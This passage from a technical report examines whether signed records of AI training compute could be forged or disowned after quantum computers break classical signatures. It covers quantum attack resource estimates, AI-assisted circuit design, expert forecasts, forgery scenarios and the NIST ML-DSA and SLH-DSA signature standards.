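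| Machine | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting grid, 2019 estimate | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Superconducting grid, 2025 estimate | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Superconducting grid, 2026 estimate | Bitcoin's 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Pinnacle, long-range links | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
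| Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits | Bitcoin's 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| Movable atoms | P-256 | 26,000 | a few days |

Only the first two rows have the same target and the same hardware model, so only the twentyfold drop between them is due to better methods alone. The third row keeps roughly the same hardware but is for an easier key. The smaller machines need qubits or connections that nobody has yet shown working at that scale, so the column as a whole does not show a like-for-like fall from 20 million to 26,000.

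### The cost of breaking P-384

The March 2027 record has a P-384 signature, which would take a somewhat larger machine to break than a signature on a 256-bit curve. Babbush and colleagues use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, which would be around 1,700 for P-384. Based on the earlier calculation from Schrottenloher's circuits, the gate count is roughly 300 million. If physical qubits grow in proportion to logical ones, a superconducting grid would need about 750,000 physical qubits and would run for an hour and a quarter. The atomic machine, scaled up in the same way, would need about 40,000 atoms and perhaps two weeks.

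These extrapolations could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, if quantum hardware is growing quickly, P-384 would probably remain secure for only a year or two longer than Bitcoin's curve.

### Circuits designed by AI

AI systems now help reduce the quantum resources the attack needs. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed quantum circuits and a separate program checked and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the search found circuits that used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known ones.

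The eighth task was modular inversion, the division step in adding two curve points. According to *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), this is the most complicated part of the addition and accounts for much of the resources it needs. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it can't just discard intermediate results, and this had made a fast classical method called divsteps impractical. The AI search found a different way to keep the circuit reversible, which makes divsteps usable.

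Google's decision to withhold its circuits does not seem to have gained much time. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open, automated search for more efficient point-addition circuits. By October, Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, was examining one that stays within Google's published gate limit and uses 893 logical qubits, a quarter fewer than the 1,200 in Google's smaller version. The number of physical qubits may fall by less, because the area that makes magic states does not shrink with the circuit.

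*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to redesign Gidney's whole calculation for RSA-2048. Gidney's method looks up a table of precomputed values separately for each of about 20,000 small primes, while the new circuits share each lookup among as many as 24 primes. One of the new circuits needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, compared with Gidney's 6.4 billion gates and 1,435 qubits. The product of qubits and gates, a rough measure of the total resources needed, is 70% below the lowest Gidney achieved. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve still takes only about 7% as many gates, so the curve remains the easier target.

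Another AI result drew more attention. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for attacking the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The algorithm does not bring forward the date when quantum computers could break classical signatures. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that it would be far slower than known attacks at the key sizes in use.

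### Hardware at the end of 2026

Existing machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). Membrey counts only machines with low enough error rates and puts the number of qubits in the hundreds. Even the atomic design would need many times that number, and the superconducting grid for P-384 would need more than a thousand times as many qubits with such error rates.

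Better qubits matter about as much as more of them. In 2024, Google's Willow chip showed that the surface code works on a small scale. It held one logical qubit in 101 physical ones, with an error about once in 700 cycles. Widening the patch of qubits by two cut the errors by slightly more than half, whereas the estimates are based on a tenfold cut. At Willow's noise levels, a logical qubit good enough for a week-long attack would take something like 15,000 physical qubits instead of 1,700. The machine also has to correct errors continuously for hours or weeks while it calculates.

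The projected date depends on the machine's design. If the best machine today has 500 good qubits, the number doubles every year, and errors fall as fast as the designs require, an atomic machine with 40,000 qubits would arrive in 2033. A superconducting one with 750,000 would arrive in 2037, just before the dispute over the March 2027 record. If doubling takes two years, the dates become 2039 and 2048. Nobody has good evidence for either growth rate, and a better circuit could make all four dates earlier.

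### Forecasts

The best-known survey of specialists comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. Membrey reports that in the latest edition, the average chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years was between 28% and 49%, the highest so far. The experts choose from ranges of probability, so the lower figure averages the low ends of those ranges and the higher figure averages the high ends. Only the higher figure fits Membrey's description of nearly even odds; the lower is closer to one in four. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which includes post-quantum encryption in its product. In support of his view, he argues that the attack requires fewer and fewer computing resources while the machines improve, and that AI is speeding up discovery.

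The survey covers a machine that can break RSA-2048 within a day. Forging an old record does not require that speed, so a machine capable of forgery could come earlier. The experts also probably answered before most of the 2026 results.

Companies that build the machines tend to be more definite. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM promised 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates in 2029, then 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates in 2033 or later. The first machine would be too small for any of these attacks. The second would have enough logical qubits for P-384, but IBM's gates are simpler than Toffoli gates, so a billion of them would do less computation than a billion Toffoli gates. These are targets set by a company that wants customers and investors, and delays are common in this field.

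Some sceptics doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for about two decades that the noise in quantum devices will stay too high for error correction to succeed. Willow's result is evidence against this, but the chip had only one logical qubit, so it doesn't show whether 1,700 will work together for hours. Others expect the engineering to take a long time. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, after Anthropic's November announcement, security experts pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from use outside research labs.

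The survey's range seems a reasonable guide for the mid-2030s. Even the lower figure is a high risk for a record that people may need to trust in 2038. The atomic designs are a good reason not to rule out the early 2030s.

### A secret break

The first party able to forge a signature may not announce it. A government with that power gains most while its rivals still trust the old algorithms. Britain similarly kept its wartime reading of Germany's Enigma messages secret until the 1970s. Open research is also becoming a poorer guide to how close such a computer is, since Babbush and colleagues now think researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks.

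A machine with 750,000 superconducting qubits would be hard to hide, because it would need a large cooling plant, specialist suppliers and many physicists who would otherwise be publishing. One with 40,000 atoms might be much easier to hide. The smaller designs therefore make a secret machine more plausible, as well as bringing forward the date when one might exist.

Someone, perhaps with the help of AI, might find a method fast enough to break signatures on ordinary computers. In early December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. After these private warnings, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum algorithms, Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private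 warnings*.

The agencies did not name the affected systems. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA, in its guidance, does not describe any of the algorithms it wants removed as broken, and that it accepts 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The NSA therefore probably doesn't believe that RSA as a whole has been broken. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Lynn (2026, *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*) that AI seemed to have undermined some foundations of widely used cryptography, but he acknowledged that there was no specific evidence that the timeline had changed.

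Old bitcoins might provide a clearer sign. Babbush and colleagues count about 1.7 million whose public keys anyone can read, and many of the owners have probably lost their private keys. If large numbers of these coins suddenly moved, theft with a quantum computer would be a leading explanation. But a government keeping its quantum computer secret would leave them alone. Quantum computers should also be able to break Bitcoin's shorter keys before they can break P-384, so a theft would not prove that anyone could yet forge the March 2027 record.

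Public experiments could give earlier warning. If a quantum computer broke 32-bit curve keys and then 64-bit ones, researchers would know that the whole attack works and could estimate how much larger a machine they would need to break P-384. A valid signature on a statement that the device could not have made would be more direct evidence of forgery, although a stolen key would explain it equally well. A confirmed quantum forgery would prove that the break date had passed, but not when. If no forgery were found, a government could still have such a machine and be using it sparingly.

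## How a later break affects records already signed

A quantum computer able to break classical cryptography would create three separate dangers, and only one of them concerns archives.

The best-known danger from quantum computers is to secrets. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone copies encrypted traffic now and decrypts it once a quantum computer can recover the keys. If a customer sends private data to a rented H100 in 2027 over a connection that uses elliptic-curve key exchange, an eavesdropper who saved the traffic might be able to read the data in 2038.

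An attacker can start impersonating a GPU live only after the break date. The attacker recovers the GPU's attestation key, answers a verifier's fresh nonce with a false report, and perhaps receives data intended for a genuine machine.

A forger who wants to backdate a record also has to wait until the signature scheme is broken, but the false record describes something that supposedly happened before then. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this "harvest-now, forge-later". The name is slightly misleading, since the forger needs to collect only the public key. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which has a system for signing audit records of AI used in medicine and finance, so he has a commercial interest in the threat. But hospitals and banks commonly keep such logs for ten years or longer, and he plans for retention periods of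 10 to 30 years. At 1,000 AI jobs a day, a company would accumulate nearly four million signed records in a decade.

A slow quantum computer is more useful for backdated forgery than for live impersonation. If NVIDIA's remote service changes its signing key along with its 24-hour certificate, an attacker who needs ten days to recover the key is too late to impersonate the service, because verifiers will reject the expired certificate. The attacker could still use the key to forge a token dated within those 24 hours. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) defines a cryptographically relevant quantum computer as one that can break classical algorithms "within a practical timeframe", and for someone forging old records that timeframe could be months.

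### Why signatures seem less urgent than encryption

Most plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography start with encryption. Under a US executive order of June 2026, federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect key establishment, the step in which two machines agree on an encryption key, in their most sensitive systems, and another year to protect signatures (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). The gap is wider in practice. *Post-Quantum Authentication*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes post-quantum key establishment as already in deployment and authentication as far behind.

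The reasoning behind this order has four premises:

1. An attacker can store encrypted data today and read it later, so encryption has to change long before the break date.
2. Collecting signatures today doesn't enable anyone to forge one before the break date.
3. People check a signature when they receive it, and a later break cannot undo that check.
4. Once quantum computers can forge classical signatures, people can stop accepting them.

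If all four are true, signatures need to change only by the break date.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), gives an official version of this argument. It states that an authentication system remains secure if its algorithms and keys are "secure when the authentication is performed". Such systems may therefore keep using classical algorithms until quantum computers can break them. Operators will then have to disable authentication that uses those algorithms. This passage covers verifying the identity of users and machines, and the draft applies the same reasoning to authentication in network protocols. A separate passage on signed email and documents warns that attackers may later decrypt stored email, but does not discuss forging old documents. The final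 version (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) also has separate sections for authentication and document signing.

The argument works well when a challenge is answered and checked on the same day. If an inspector sends a nonce to a GPU in 2027 and verifies the signed report that day, a quantum computer built in 2037 cannot have produced the report. The inspector was right to accept it and can still believe it in 2038.

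An archive does not meet the third premise, because people may check a signature years after receiving it. A court that first opens the March 2027 file in 2038 will be checking the signature when the algorithm may no longer be secure. The inspector has the same problem when rechecking the file, unless someone can show that it has not changed since 2027.

The fourth premise doesn't carry over to archives either. A login system can reject all classical signatures from a certain day and give its users new keys. An archive that did so would throw out its genuine records along with any forgeries. NIST's "legacy use" status allows an algorithm only for processing already protected information, for example to verify an old signature. But after the break date, a verifier can't tell from a classical signature whether it was made before the break. If whoever has the quantum computer keeps it secret,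 people may also not know that the break date has passed.

Upgrading the hardware later does not protect earlier records. Even if every new AI chip uses post-quantum signatures from 2031, a forger in 2038 can date a false record 2027, when classical signatures were normal.

The draft includes a planning rule called Mosca's theorem. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secure, Y the years needed for the transition, and Z the years until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists. An organisation must start the transition before X + Y exceeds Z. Moody and colleagues apply the rule to encrypted data, but for signed records X can be the number of years the records must remain credible. If compute records must remain credible for 11 years and the hardware takes five years to change, X + Y is 16. Counting from December 2026, a quantum computer that arrived before December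 2042 would break the signatures on some records while people still needed them.

The holder of a signed record can strengthen it by adding a timestamp at any time before the break date, whereas nobody can protect an encrypted file once an attacker has copied it. Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms is therefore somewhat less urgent for signatures on records than for encryption, provided that somebody protects the old records in the meantime.

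### Four ways to misuse a broken signature

The March 2027 record lists a total of 8×10^24 operations, but the accuser in 2038 claims it was 2×10^25. A broken signature could help either side lie about the total.

If the company did exceed the limit, it could forge a record of compliance, with a total of 8×10^24, and sign it with the recovered key of a machine it owned in 2027. Most of the record would be true, because the company already has the real model weights, start date and certificates. The same forgery in 2027 would have required extracting a key from a chip or tampering with the counting program, but in 2038 the company would need only a quantum computer, or a friendly government that had one.

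If the company is innocent, a rival government could forge an incriminating record without access to the company's hardware and claim that someone had leaked it. A false total for the declared run would contradict the record the company filed, so a careful forger might instead invent a second, undeclared run. The company would then have to prove that this run never happened. A complete log of its machines would help. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 GPUs would take about 58 days to perform 2×10^25 operations, and a log that accounted for every day might show that the machines had no time for the run.

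An altered record may be more convincing than an invented one, because the unchanged details will be correct when investigators check them. A forger could change the compute figure from 8×10^24 to 2×10^25, keep the run identifier, the hash of the weights and the nonce, and sign the new text. Other details may also have to change. For example, if the record lists 10,000 GPUs running for 23 days, they could not have done two and a half times the work in that time.

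Kao defines several security properties for audit records, and not all of them depend on the signature. "Audit integrity" means that an attacker who can make the system record any events they choose still can't produce a valid record that the system did not make. Anyone who recovers a classical signing key can break this property. "Non-equivocation" means that an attacker can't produce two valid logs that have the same short summary but differ at some step. If the summary is a hash of all the records, the attacker would have to find two logs with the same hash, and having the signing key doesn't make that easier. An auditor who kept the 2027 summary could still detect an altered log, even if every signature in it were valid.

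A violator can also disown a genuine record without having a quantum computer. Suppose the company did use 2×10^25 operations, the counting program correctly signed that total, and a former employee publishes the record in 2038. The company replies that anyone with a quantum computer could have forged it. To be believed, the company only has to convince people that such a computer probably exists, rather than prove the record was forged.

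### Deniability

Some cryptographers have tried to make this kind of denial possible on purpose. Email servers use a system called DKIM to sign outgoing messages, which helps stop spam and impersonation. The signatures also let anyone who steals an email prove to others that it is authentic. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) gives the example of emails from the Democratic National Committee and others that WikiLeaks published in 2016. Outsiders could authenticate emails using signatures from Google's mail server, in some cases contradicting party officials who had disowned them.

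KeyForge would keep signatures from authenticating stolen emails by publishing, after a delay, the information needed to forge a signature. The receiving server can still rely on the signature when an email arrives, because outsiders cannot yet forge it. Later anyone can, so a valid signature on a stolen email no longer proves anything to a third party. A quantum computer would have a similar effect on compute records, although nobody designed the records to work that way.

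The effect would be weaker at first, since only a few parties would own such a computer. Specter and colleagues also consider email signatures that only the sender and recipient can make. They think this protects the sender less than letting everyone forge signatures, because a thief's copy is less credible if the thief could have made it without breaking into any account. For compute records, too, the persuasiveness of a denial would depend on who presented the evidence. A company's denial would be fairly persuasive if the evidence came from a government with a large quantum programme, but less so if it came from a former employee, unless the company could plausibly suggest that a government had supplied the file.

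A company could also start denying its signed records well before the break date. A forger needs a working quantum computer, but a company can claim forgery as soon as enough people believe that some government might secretly have one. Specialists already take the prospect of such a machine seriously.

### Who holds the copies

How well each misuse works depends largely on whether anyone outside the company has had a copy since 2027.

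| Misuse | Only the company kept records | Another party also has a copy from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Violator invents a clean record | The company deletes the real record, and nothing contradicts the false one | The real record contradicts the false one |
| Rival invents an incriminating record | The company can produce its own record, but the rival can call that a forgery | A neutral holder can support the company, though perhaps not against the claim of a secret second run |
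| Someone alters a genuine record | The company can alter it undetected; if an outsider does so, it is one side's word against the other's | Comparing the two versions reveals the change |
| Violator disowns a genuine record | The company can simply delete it | The holder can produce it, but has to show that it dates from 2027 |

Once a signature scheme is broken, a forged record can have a valid signature even if an opponent holds an authentic copy. Comparing the two versions reveals the conflict, but running the verification program cannot settle it because both can pass. The conflict alone does not show which version is false, since the opponent may be the forger. Matching copies are stronger evidence if they come from governments that distrust each other, because those governments would have had little reason to agree on a false version. If only the maker holds a record, there is no independent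 copy to compare it with.

In 1988 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, addressed a similar problem in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The paper considers a system that collects data in one country to show another whether the host is obeying a treaty, and it presumes that both countries are willing to deceive. Simmons's solution chains together two or more private authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery then requires all the parties to cooperate. No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic, so a country should not be able to disown a record by leaking its own key. If the channels used classical signatures, however, one party with a quantum computer could recover all the keys and forge records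 alone.

International organisations differ in how widely they share their evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes information on nuclear reactors, while the test-ban organisation shares its seismic and radionuclide data with member states. Other information is closely guarded. Sharing compute records with every member state would create the most independent copies. Companies would probably object to revealing details of their training runs, but governments could hold hashes of the records instead.

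Independent copies would be useful even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer, because signing keys can also leak through theft, insiders or faulty equipment. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* quotes a NIST report's warning that compromised token-signing keys can undermine entire systems.

### Could the risk be small?

There are good reasons to worry less about forged compute records. The first machines able to break P-384 will be rare and expensive, and their owners will have more valuable targets. A government with a secret machine would be especially cautious, because an exposed forgery could reveal that the machine exists. Most disputes may also end within a year or two of the training run, while the hardware still exists and the signature is still secure. Investigators would also have other evidence, such as chip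 purchases, electricity bills and staff testimony.

The rarity of the machines is only partly reassuring, because their likely owners are also likely to be involved in AI disputes. The United States and China lead in AI and have large quantum programmes, and Google builds both quantum chips and leading AI models. The argument about secrecy is stronger, and forged compute records would probably be uncommon in the first few years after the break date. At first, the more likely problem seems to be companies disowning genuine records, since that requires only suspicion that a machine exists.

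Some treaty disputes last for years. DeSutter (2009), who headed the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, describes one under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about SS-23 missiles in allied countries. The administration of the first President Bush declared this bad faith, but the question of who "possessed" the missiles remained open. The United States later found that each missile had a connecting section that would allow it to carry a nuclear warhead. Many compute disputes would probably be shorter, since a 2027 model will be obsolete long before 2038. But an old compute total could still matter for newer models built on the same weights.

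A government can reach a conclusion from other evidence. US officials review all available intelligence and other relevant information when they assess treaty compliance, according to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal. Even so, the data or the obligations are often unclear, and the finding may be no firmer than "likely violation". Compute limits could be even harder to judge this way. Purchase records might show that the company owned 10,000 GPUs, and electricity bills might show that it kept them busy, but neither would reliably show whether it trained for 23 days or 58 if the GPUs answered chatbot queries the rest of the time. If the total compute is near the limit, the signed record may be the only precise evidence.

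## The 2024 post-quantum signature standards

On 13 August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers. It had invited proposals in 2016, received 82, and chosen the first winners after three rounds of public analysis. The standards belong to a numbered series called FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards):

- FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, a method by which two machines agree on an encryption key. It protects traffic from "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, but it can't sign anything. A chip that adopted only FIPS 203 would still produce forgeable records.
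- FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, a general-purpose signature scheme that relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices.
- FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions.

### The problem behind ML-DSA

Recovering an ML-DSA private key means solving a problem called learning with errors. Take two equations in two small secret numbers, s and t, with all arithmetic mod 101:

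17s + 42t = b₁

63s + 8t = b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are exact, school algebra gives s and t. But suppose that whoever published b₁ and b₂ first added a secret error of −1, 0 or 1 to each. An attacker can eliminate t by multiplying the first equation by 8 and the second by 42, then subtracting, but the combined error can then be as large as 50. No two numbers mod 101 are more than 50 apart, so the answer could be almost anything.

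With only two unknowns, the attacker can still try every small value of s and t. ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, has 1,792 unknowns and 2,048 equations, mod 8,380,417, and every secret value and every error is between −2 and 2. The error-free results form a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The attacker has a point near the grid and has to find the grid point it came from. Shor's algorithm does not help because nobody has published a way to turn these noisy equations into a repetition that a quantum Fourier transform could find quickly.

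### How ML-DSA signs a record

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) describes signing as a commitment, a challenge and a response. A toy version with one secret number, again mod 101, shows how these fit together. The public key is A = 37 and T = 73. The private key is s = 2, with an error e = −1, since 37 × 2 − 1 = 73. To sign a compute record, the device takes three steps:

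1. Commitment: it picks a fresh secret number y between −20 and 20, say 10. It computes 37 × 10 = 370, which is 67 mod 101, and rounds this to 70.
2. Challenge: it hashes the record together with the 70 and turns the hash into a small number c, say 1.
3. Response: it computes z = y + c·s = 12.

The signature consists of c and z. The verifier computes A·z − c·T = 444 − 73 = 371, which is 68 mod 101, and rounds it to 70. Hashing the 70 with the record should give c = 1 again. The device had 67 where the verifier has 68, because the error e has not cancelled out, but both numbers round to 70.

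The verifier also checks that z is small. Without that rule, a forger could pick any commitment, compute the challenge and find a suitable z by ordinary algebra. A forger also cannot start from a small z and work backwards, because the commitment determines the hash and therefore the challenge. In the toy version, the challenge c has only three possible values (−1, 0 and 1), so a forger could guess it, but in ML-DSA-87 it has about 2^257 possible values.

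However, the response can reveal the private key. A z of 22 is possible only if y was 20 and c·s was 2, so anyone who saw it would know s. Less extreme values also leak a little, because the secret shifts z on average. The device therefore discards any response above 18 or below −18 and starts again with a new y. Within the remaining range, every response is equally likely whatever the secret is, so the signature reveals nothing about s. A second check discards attempts in which the rounding could reveal information about e.

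In ML-DSA-87, the numbers in y range from about -524,000 to 524,000, and the secret can shift each one by at most 120. A single number rarely fails, but all 1,792 must pass, and the second check covers another 2,048, so a signature takes 3.85 attempts on average. Roughly one signature in 400 takes more than 20 attempts, so chip designers can't assume a fixed signing time.

The device must never use the same y for two records, because subtracting one response from the other would cancel y and expose the private key. ECDSA has the same weakness if a device repeats its secret number k. By default, ML-DSA derives y from a stored secret, the message and fresh randomness, so a faulty random number generator would not by itself expose the key. NIST also permits a version without fresh randomness, but advises against it where attackers might measure the device's power use or disturb its calculations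 and no other safeguard prevents this. AI chips usually fit that description, because they may be in a building run by the company whose conduct they record.

### One-time signatures from hashes

SLH-DSA is much larger and slower than ML-DSA, but its building blocks are simpler. The most basic one is a signature that is safe to use only once.

The signer hashes a secret random value 15 times, feeding each result into the next hash, and publishes the last result. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes. The verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the result matches the public value. Anyone who has seen this signature can keep hashing to sign any number from 10 to 15, but can't sign a lower number because that would mean inverting the hash function.

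A checksum prevents this. Suppose the message is the two digits 9 and 4. The signer adds up how far each digit is below 15, which gives 6 + 11 = 17, and signs this checksum with two more chains. A forger who raises either digit lowers the checksum, and signing a lower checksum would require going backwards along a chain.

The protection fails if the signer uses the same chains for a second message. Suppose that message is 4 and 9, which also has a checksum of 17. The forger now has the value after four hashes for both digits and can compute every later one. The forger can therefore sign 5 and 8, a message the signer never signed, because its checksum is 17 too.

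With real messages, forging takes more effort but is still practical. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) divides a 256-bit hash into 64 digits from 0 to 15 and adds three checksum digits. After two signatures, each digit of a new hash has about a 70% chance of being at least as high as the lower of the two signed digits in the same position. All 64 digits meet this condition roughly once in 10 billion attempts. The checksum makes success rarer, but a single GPU can compute billions of hashes a second, and the forger can keep changing a harmless detail of the false record until a version works.

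### LMS and XMSS

A device needs to sign more than one report, so XMSS collects many one-time keys under a single public key with a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the public key. Each signature contains a one-time signature and the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to compute the root from that one-time key.

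An XMSS tree with 20 levels holds 1,048,576 one-time keys. Each signature contains 67 chain values and 20 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, about 2,800 bytes in total, which is smaller than an ML-DSA-87 signature. LMS works similarly. NIST approved both XMSS and LMS in 2020, together with versions that combine several trees.

LMS and XMSS are "stateful", meaning that the signer has to remember which one-time keys it has used. Moody and colleagues give this as the reason the schemes are not for general use. An honest operator could reuse a key by accident after restoring a machine from a backup, because that would also restore an old value of the counter that tracks used keys. A dishonest operator who can reset the counter inside a chip could make it sign two different reports with one key and then forge a third. The schemes are therefore poorly suited to a GPU held by the company under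 inspection, although a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year in a guarded room can keep count reliably.

### SLH-DSA and the tree of trees

SLH-DSA needs no counter because each key pair contains so many smaller keys that the signer can choose among them at random. The SLH-DSA-256s version has 2^64 of them. After several billion signatures, some smaller key will probably have been used twice, so the smaller keys must remain secure after a little reuse.

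They do so with a scheme called FORS (forest of random subsets). Each FORS key has 22 trees, and each tree has 16,384 secret values. The signer hashes the message with some randomness. One part of the hash selects the FORS key, and the rest selects one secret from each of its trees. The signature reveals those 22 secrets. To forge a signature under that key, an attacker needs a message whose 22 selected secrets have all been revealed already. Even if the key has signed twice, a new hash has about one chance in 2^286 of meeting this condition.

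No device could build a single tree over 2^64 keys, so SLH-DSA uses eight layers of smaller trees. The tree at the top has 256 one-time keys, and each signs the root of a tree in the layer below. This repeats down to the bottom layer, whose one-time keys sign the FORS keys. The device derives all its secrets from one short seed, so for each signature it computes only the eight trees on the path from the chosen FORS key to the top. The one-time keys are safe because each only ever signs one thing, the root or FORS key directly beneath it.

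The verifier starts with the message and the revealed secrets, works up through the layers, and checks that the final hash equals the public key. Verification takes a few thousand hashes. Signing with the smallest version, SLH-DSA-128s, takes 2.2 million hash calls by NIST's count, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz server processor.

An SLH-DSA-256s signature is large because it has to contain one random value, 22 secrets with 14 neighbouring hashes each, eight one-time signatures of 67 values each, and 64 more neighbouring hashes. These add up to 931 values of 32 bytes, or 29,792 bytes.

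### Sizes and storage

NIST sorts post-quantum schemes into categories by strength. Breaking a scheme in category 1, 3 or 5 should be at least as hard as finding a 128-, 192- or 256-bit key, respectively, for the AES cipher by brute force. Breaking one in category 2 should be at least as hard as finding a collision in a 256-bit hash. Classical signatures have no category because Shor's algorithm breaks them all.

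| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Security category | One million signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | None | 0.38 GB |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | None | 0.06 GB |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | None | 0.10 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2 | 2.4 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3 | 3.3 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5 | 4.6 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 1 | 7.9 GB |
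| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 16,224 | 3 | 16.2 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 5 | 29.8 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | 5 | 49.9 GB |

The "s" versions of SLH-DSA have smaller signatures, while the "f" versions sign faster. Some documents give the wrong signature size for ML-DSA-87. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026), a NIST slide deck, still lists 4,595 bytes, the figure from before the standard. A designer who reserved that much space would be 32 bytes short.

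Certificates add more data than the record's own signature. If every record carried five certificates, as in the H100's chain, each with a public key and a signature, a million records would need about 1.1 GB of cryptographic data with P-384, 41 GB with ML-DSA-87 and 179 GB with SLH-DSA-256s. Even 179 GB would fit on a laptop, and an archive could store each certificate once instead of a million times.

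Storage matters only if chips report very often. If 10,000 GPUs each signed one report a minute, they would make 5.3 billion signatures a year. These would take up 0.5 TB with P-384, 24 TB with ML-DSA-87 and 157 TB with SLH-DSA-256s. A large AI company could afford to store any of these. With SLH-DSA, the small security processor inside each GPU would probably become a bottleneck long before storage did.

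### Which assumptions are likely to last

If someone found a way to break ML-DSA in 2035, a forger could backdate records signed with it, just as a forger with a quantum computer could backdate records signed with ECDSA. For a record that must stay credible for decades, the choice of mathematical assumption should therefore matter more than a few kilobytes of signature size.

SLH-DSA has the safer assumption because it adds very little to what people must already believe. It relies on a hash function being hard to invert and on several related properties. Any archive already relies on hashes to identify model weights and detect altered files, and ML-DSA hashes the message too. If SHA-2 and its successors failed completely, every scheme in the table would also fail.

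Anyone relying on an ML-DSA signature must also believe that lattice problems are hard. Oded Regev introduced one of these problems, learning with errors, in 2005, so researchers have had less time to attack it than factoring or hash functions. ML-DSA keeps its keys small by using polynomials in place of single numbers, which gives its equations a regular structure that might one day help an attacker. Its resistance to forgery, unlike its resistance to key recovery, depends on a further lattice problem that NIST describes as nonstandard.

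Two episodes justify caution about newer mathematics. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme in the third round of NIST's competition, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was not based on lattices, but like the lattice schemes it had survived years of expert study. Then in April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve some versions of learning with errors efficiently. Other researchers found a fatal mistake within about a week, and the algorithm would not have applied to ML-DSA's parameters even if it had been correct. Still, for several days leading specialists could not say whether it was right.

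AI systems now search for attacks too. Anthropic's November 2026 quantum algorithm targets the lattice mathematics that ML-KEM and ML-DSA share. It is slower than known attacks at the key sizes in use, so it is no reason to distrust an ML-DSA signature today. But it may be a reason to expect similar results, and the next one could be faster.

The NSA responded to the AI companies' private warnings to US agencies by calling for a faster move to the post-quantum algorithms, so the warnings were probably not about those algorithms.

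Hash-based signatures have also had a setback. In 2022, three NIST cryptographers found a way to forge signatures in the category 5 version of SPHINCS+, the design that became SLH-DSA, when it used SHA-256. The attack needed about 2^40 times less work than the designers had claimed, but was still far from practical. It exploited the way the scheme used SHA-256 rather than a flaw in the hash function itself. In the final standard, NIST uses SHA-512 for the affected steps in categories 3 and 5.

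NIST has not changed the parameters of either scheme since publication. Its February 2026 note on FIPS 204 lists only minor errors to fix in a future revision. In June 2026 Dustin Moody, who works on the standards at NIST, wrote that it had no current plans to revise FIPS 205. He was replying to *SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths* (conduition, 2026), a developer's request for more flexible hash chains. Both statements predate Anthropic's result, but it gives NIST no reason to enlarge the keys. NIST plans to review each standard every five years, which puts the first reviews in 2029.

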